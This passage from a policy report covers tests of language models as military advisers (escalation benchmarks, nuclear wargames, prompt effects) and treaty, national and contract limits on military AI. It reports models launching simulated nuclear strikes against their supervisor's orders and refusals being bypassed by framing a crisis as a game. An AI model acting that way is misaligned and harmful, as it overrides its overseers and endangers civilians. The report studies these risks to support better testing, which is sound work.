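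Adding sentences about the threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the nuclear share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

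### Why instability matters as much as the average

Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of answers. The first always does so in the same 20 crises out of 100 and never in the other 80. The second does so one time in five in every crisis. Testers can find the first model's 20 crises, study them and warn its users. An officer who asks the second model once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. Asking five times gives a 67% chance of at least one recommendation to make a nuclear threat, and an aide who wants one could keep asking until the model recommends it, then show the leader only that answer.

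Real models lie between these extremes, but some are close to the second. According to Jensen and colleagues, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

Instability also makes dangerous advice easy to miss in testing. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 10% of its answers to a question, a test of five runs has a 59% chance of missing the recommendation. Testers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

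Human advisers also disagree, and their disagreement can be a useful sign that a decision is close. A staff that asked a model the same question 30 times might learn from the spread of answers, but someone who asks once sees only one answer and the reasons given for it, and can't tell how much the answers vary.

A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of answers.

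### A calmer prompt and a lower temperature

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple remedies. One was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions, and the other was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. They repeated the peaceful starting scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten simulations for each change.

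| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking for private notes on balancing aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking for private notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted worked much better than telling it what researchers know about escalation. There were no nuclear strikes in the simulations with the de-escalation prompt, though there had been only about six in the ten original runs. The nations still escalated over time, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

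Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results give anyone already using such a model good reason to try these changes, which take almost no resources, but they are weaker evidence that the models are fit to give advice. The study covered only one small model. It also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a model that gave in to every demand would get an excellent score.

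A lower temperature mostly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might remove much of the disagreement between runs, but it would not remove the effects of different wording. Elbaum and Panter note that an earlier benchmark found large differences between models even at a temperature of zero.

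If 50 words of instructions can halve a model's escalation score, different wording might double it. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a model that advises the military is therefore helping to set policy on the use of force, so those instructions need the same scrutiny as rules of engagement.

### Do the games reward winning?

Payne's game rewards escalation. Each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player who makes a concession loses territory and gets no benefit in return, such as a ceasefire or lives saved. Several scenarios also include a warning that the player will lose its allies if it backs down. The eight conciliatory options were therefore mostly bad moves, so the fact that no model used them is weaker evidence about the models than it first seems.

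The scoring can't explain everything, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A symbolic concession ranks only slightly below returning to pre-crisis positions, so a model would have given up very little by offering one, but even the models that were losing never did so.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models an extreme incentive to win. Each model advised a nation called Alpha on the last move of a game. They were told that Alpha's leaders expected them to win. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, Alpha was certain to win anyway, but GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in at least 87% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched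 in that version, but launched in 90% of English runs when Alpha would otherwise lose.

The prompt cast the models as advisers, and a good adviser brings up important downsides that the client has left out. This weakens the defense that the models that launched were only playing the game they were given. In the English runs where Alpha was already winning, 13 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers used moral language, such as references to civilian deaths. The model launched in 1 of those 13 and in 11 of the other 17. Thinking about victims may have caused the restraint, but these results do not prove it, and the link is worth testing.

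GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a course of action | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory over up to 40 turns | Tactical threshold crossed in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Hold more territory when time runs out | Tactical threshold crossed in 100% of appearances |
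| Touchent | Win with one move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, no single number could describe how readily GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons. An army that wanted reassurance could choose the first test, and a critic who wanted an alarming result could choose the last.

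A game can reward winning and still be a fair test of a model, because real leaders want to win, face deadlines and sometimes describe a crisis to their advisers in one-sided terms. Restraint that disappears under those conditions would be of little use in a war. Models need to be tested both under those conditions and under others.

### Do fixed options force the choice?

A model that has to pick from a list may choose a threat because the list omits the option it would otherwise recommend. To check this, Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers (19%) and in 39% of answers on the other three subjects.

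Two experts then compared the models' own proposals with the original options. For 28 of the 40 proposals, at least one expert thought the closest option was the one the model had usually chosen before. Only one proposal included anything nuclear. The list of options therefore seems to have distorted the escalation results only moderately, although the check was small. It probably distorted the arms control results more, because in 14 of 24 answers the models rejected the choice between cooperating and not cooperating and proposed cooperating on conditions instead.

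The escalation list also leaves out asking for more information, consulting allies and sending the enemy a private message. In a real crisis, the best advice may be to do one of these. President Kennedy's decision in 1962 to wait after the loss of the U-2 would have to count as "no escalation", the same category as ignoring the attack.

### Compared with whom?

Payne calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments face real deaths, unlike players in a game. Officers given the same scenarios might also have used nuclear weapons in the game as the deadline approached. Some human teams do launch nuclear attacks in wargames, as they did in the one with 580 players.

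Nobody has published results for people in Payne's game. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers either, because experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need a wide range of experts. Of these studies, only Lamparth and colleagues' had people play the same game as the models, and it suggests that models may choose some actions more often than people and others less often. Without a human baseline, buyers can use a nuclear share of 8% or 23% to rank models, but they cannot tell whether even the best one is more cautious than their own staff.

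Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game played only by language models provides data about the models and not about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict what governments will do. It is not a reason to stop testing language models as advisers, because those tests are meant to show how the models behave.

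Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public texts learns mostly from the exaggeration. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024. It is plausible but untested. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with many more texts about restraint, and comparing their advice.

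### Does restraint in a test carry over to use?

Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. These models would have scored as very safe on a test that counted refusals, but a user could get round the refusal, perhaps without meaning to, by calling the crisis an exercise.

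A model's restraint can also depend on language. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Most of the other models showed no such effect, mainly because they launched nearly every time in any language. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues used only English, so its results may not hold for an army that works in another language.

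The model an army uses may also differ from the one researchers tested. Engineers might retrain it on classified documents or weaken its safeguards so that it will discuss targets. The results for GPT-4-Base show how a model can behave without safety training. But none of these studies can rule out that models would act more cautiously in real use than in a test, where they might treat an obviously invented crisis as a game with nothing at stake.

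Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models in high-stakes simulations. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. None of the studies discussed above includes a model released in the second half of 2026. Today's models could be much better advisers than GPT-5.2, or worse ones, and the older results cannot replace testing them.

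### What an adequate test would contain

An army should test the whole system it plans to use, including the standing instructions, the documents and tools the model can use, and the language its officers work in. The tests should repeat every question, shuffle the order of the options, vary the country, and check whether the options leave out answers the model would give. Jensen and colleagues recommend much of this.

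The test should also change one pressure at a time. Testers could run each of the 76 escalation scenarios with and without a deadline, and with leaders who want either to win or to end the crisis with the least loss. Running these four versions of each scenario 29 times would take about 8,800 answers. Jensen and colleagues collected more than 47,000 per model, so this test should be affordable. Some scenarios should reward concessions, for example by letting a withdrawal lead to a ceasefire. Others should contain an accident or a false report, to see whether the model recommends waiting for more information.

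The results should show both how well the advice served the country's aims and how far it escalated the crisis, since a bad adviser could score well on either measure alone. They should also report the worst answers and how often they occurred, because an average can hide a rare recommendation to launch a nuclear strike.

The most expensive part would be measuring how the advice affects people. Teams of officers would face the same crises with and without the model, and some of the advice would be deliberately bad. If 10% of teams threatened nuclear force without the model and 20% did so with it, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 21 teams in total. A smaller trial could still detect a very large effect, but a null result from 21 teams would be weak evidence that the advice has no effect.

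An independent reviewer should also check the models' raw answers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects errors in its own first release, which tested models on strategic games. A hidden zero in the analysis produced a false finding about the effect of framing, and when the software could not read an answer, it recorded a default value as the model's choice. A similar default in a military test could record a model's failure to answer as a choice of restraint.

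The same audit found that newer versions of a model did not change steadily in one direction, which is another reason to retest after every update. Two of the seven models it tested have since been withdrawn, so an army also needs to know how long its supplier will keep the tested version running.

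## Treaties, national policy and supply contracts

The three ways to impose limits on military AI are treaties between states, a government's rules for its own forces, and the terms of supply contracts. A supplier that can withdraw a model can also limit what an army does with it.

| | Treaty | National policy | Supplier's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States that join | One state's forces and officials | The customer |
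| Who can change it | The parties together | The government alone | Supplier and customer together |
| Who checks | Other states, and inspectors if the treaty provides them | The government's own reviewers and its legislature | The supplier, if it can see the use |
| What follows a breach | Protests, claims for compensation, sometimes prosecution | Discipline or loss of approval | Suspension of service or a lawsuit |

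Treaties, national policy and supply contracts also cover different systems. The CCW talks concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out software such as Maven that recommends targets to people. A supplier's terms can cover both kinds of system, but only for that supplier's products.

### Why one state can stop a treaty

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the complaint that this gives every state a de facto veto. The parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

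Major military powers take part in consensus negotiations because other states cannot outvote them, and they are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Singapore argues that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join.

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC called for a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and a ban on weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Under this plan, a munition that attacks radars by matching their signals to a fixed library could be legal within a limited area. One that added signals to its library in flight would probably fall under the first ban, and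 one that targeted soldiers under the second.

The December 2025 draft by the CCW expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems also had two parts. But its prohibitions on use covered only what international humanitarian law already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate weapons. A government can therefore accept a two-part structure without accepting any new prohibition.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

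Besides the paragraphs on control, the group's final report defines lethal autonomous weapons, states that IHL applies to them, and lists measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life. None of this is binding. The group asked the Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties, to endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

The United States praised the definition, which it said the group had long been unable to reach. Agreement on what the talks cover should make later drafting easier.

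The prohibitions are weaker than in earlier drafts. Brazil complained that the final text does not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, which Brazil regards as existing law. Cuba said the text did not reflect the two-part approach, while France and Spain said it did. These countries may disagree because they mean different things by a prohibition. A text that repeats some existing bans and then recommends measures has two parts, even if the first adds nothing to the law.

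The chair removed a paragraph about making and acquiring unlawful weapons because no wording worked. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Any non-binding text that presents a legal duty as advice could likewise lead a government to treat that duty as optional.

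Other deletions came on the last day. American and Russian diplomats pushed for them in a closed meeting without cameras or campaigners, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. One deleted passage would have required people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The *Post* relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. Its account fits Austria's public complaint about last-minute changes.

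France and the United States said the group still had to settle how states should review modified weapons. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk that they reach anyone who should not have them.

### Two more years of drafting

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before it, seven states proposed a short negotiation, and the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a longer one. Both plans would have produced a draft of a protocol that would bind the states that joined it.

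| Plan | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-state group | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted mandate | 2027 and 2028 | Draft instrument, legal force undecided |

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

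The new mandate is a step forward in one respect, because it is to draft an instrument rather than only formulate elements of one. But the opponents gave up little, since any state that opposed a treaty in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. According to Reaching Critical Will, it argued in 2025 that IHL does not require "human control" and that states disagree about what the phrase means. It wanted the group to spell out existing duties in detail instead. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups. The request is reasonable for such a technical subject, but granting it would also delay any decision about a treaty.

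Russia says IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and sees no convincing case for more restrictions. It also wants the talks to take account of states' defence interests. Its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings in November, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

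China's position lies in between. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW under a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 it proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few existing weapons would qualify. Under its definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop and learn in ways people do not expect.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria adds that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way.

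In August, the ICRC concluded that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. After the conference, it said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to do so. Stop Killer Robots had wanted a one-year deadline and says the delay endangers civilians. In August, the campaign counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the group's text. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two counts were based on different questions, so the increase does not show that more than 20 governments changed their minds.

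Russia and the United States are right that existing law already applies to a strike, whoever or whatever selected the target. But it does not specify how much testing is enough, how long a weapon may search for targets, or whether it may search for and attack people. A treaty would be most useful if it settled such questions for all its parties. The American worry that vague new terms would add to the confusion is a better reason to draft a binding text precisely than to reject one.

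### Leaving the consensus rule behind

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The resolution is not binding, but the General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a negotiating conference.

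Some supporters prefer this route because no single state could stop it. It would also include the UN members that have not joined the CCW, and the talks could cover human rights and police use of autonomous weapons as well as war. Alternatively, willing states could negotiate by themselves, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive, and India warns against parallel sets of rules. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also prefers to stay in the CCW. In August the UN and the ICRC still described the November conference as the "clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Their view may change after the conference. Some observers and former military officials already say states should be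 ready to consider another process.

More than 160 states have joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Even without the United States, Russia and China, it seems to have discouraged some states outside it from using mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could face the same difficulty, because its members might have to fight enemies that still had such weapons.

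### What the American directive requires

National policy can take effect without other countries' agreement. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

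Instead, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that testing will be realistic. They also check that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot complete its task within the time and area its commander set.

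Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they do not target people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field, with the same restriction.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

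The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

A ship's Phalanx gun would be exempt from senior approval under these rules, but a new American version of the Harpy would need it. A system whose operator approves each target within seconds would also be exempt, because it counts as semi-autonomous.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, 谭 reports. Several of the directive's provisions resemble the passages that American diplomats had removed in Geneva. Congress has required the department to report any changes to the directive, but it would have to pass a law to prevent a change.

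The American civilian-harm programme shows how quickly a government can reverse its own policy. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to place specialists in military commands, investigate harm and learn from it. Congress wrote one part, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. The Trump administration still dismantled most of the programme in 2025. It is easier for a law to keep an office open than to guarantee it enough staff or make commanders listen to them.

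France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, and officials cannot waive this limit case by case. Its defence ethics committee described such weapons in 2021 as able to change their own rules of operation and use lethal force without any human assessment of the situation. France still permits partially autonomous weapons under human command. A Harpy with a fixed library and search area might count as one of these, so the ban may affect fewer weapons than its name suggests. The government could also change this policy by itself.

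### Declarations without legal force

Governments can coordinate their policies without a treaty. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states commit to measures such as legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration also covers decision-support systems, which the CCW talks do not cover.

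A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar texts, but the major powers have drifted away:

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The later texts were more specific, which gave governments more to object to. Even so, the decline weakens the case that voluntary commitments will bring the major powers together faster than a treaty could.

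### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, and the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop both limits.

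Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. But he called current AI models "simply not reliable enough" to power them and offered to help the department improve their reliability. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

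The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, in a ruling that was also provisional, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts that month, while other agencies could use Claude.

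The limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented Claude's reported use in Maven during the war on Iran, because people approved the strikes. To prevent a mistake like the one at Minab, a contract would need terms on the quality of human review or the age of the evidence.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement at the end of February. Under it, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but will not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit therefore depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that powering an autonomous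 weapon would require a model on the weapon. But a weapon with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

Other companies have relaxed their limits. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but removed that pledge from its principles in February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

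### Should companies set such limits?

The best argument for Anthropic's limit is that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine for a purpose it has not tested, and an AI company can do the same for a model that sometimes invents facts. A company can also act within days, whereas states have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade.

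Critics answer that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. An army also needs to know that its software will keep working during a war, and a supplier that interprets its own terms might cut off service in the middle of one. If five suppliers each set different limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

These objections are stronger against a company that judges individual operations than against one that states its limits before signing. A government that knows the limits in advance can decline the contract and buy elsewhere. But the limits also give little protection, since a competitor may accept the work. If each of five capable suppliers independently had a 70% chance of refusing to supply a model for an autonomous weapon, the chance that all five would refuse is about 17%. Real suppliers influence one another, so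 the chance could be higher if they agreed on a common standard, or lower if the government punished the first to refuse.

A supplier's limit on military use of its AI system is most useful as a warning that the system may be unreliable, and as a temporary measure while legislators decide. Punishing the supplier for that warning by designating it a supply-chain risk could discourage other companies from disclosing weaknesses, which would harm the army as well as civilians.

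### Could anyone check?

A state could change its software after an inspection, a problem that also affects promises of human control over nuclear weapons. States are also reluctant to share their code. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey says that nothing in the CCW group's report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Even a state that shared its code would still have to show that the weapons in its depots were running the same version.

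Captured weapons provide some evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia computing module capable of running AI software. Such a module suggests that a drone could choose targets, but it may only help the drone navigate. The drone's behaviour may reveal more. If it switches targets after jamming has cut its link to the operator, the operator cannot be choosing them.

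In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check strikes afterwards without publishing military secrets. It works roughly like this:

1. The weapon system records its sensor data, the operator's order and the time of each strike.
2. The state calculates a hash from the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. It gives only the hash to a treaty body.
3. If someone questions a strike, the state hands over the full record, and inspectors check that it produces the same hash.

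This would make it hard to invent an approval after a strike went wrong. Inspectors could also check recorded strikes at random. If 1% of a state's recorded strikes lacked approval, a sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance. But a state could leave unapproved strikes out of the records, and a record cannot prove that the operator who pressed the button had looked at the evidence.

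A government can check its own weapons much more thoroughly because its reviewers can read the code and run tests. But those reviewers work for the government they are checking. Congress has required the Pentagon to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. This gives lawmakers some independent oversight, though they rely on the Pentagon for the facts.

Suppliers see less of how a model is used than the government does. A company that runs a model in its own cloud may be able to monitor requests, but secrecy rules can prevent this on a classified network. The company may also be unable to tell whether a list of coordinates went to an analyst or straight to a weapon. If an army downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the supplier may see nothing.

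Rules about physical features are the easiest to verify. Inspectors could test whether a captured munition has a working self-destruct device, but they could not easily tell whether its software had been set to attack people. A treaty can still work without inspections. States appear to have largely complied with the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. However, armies had much less to gain from those lasers than they expect from autonomous weapons.
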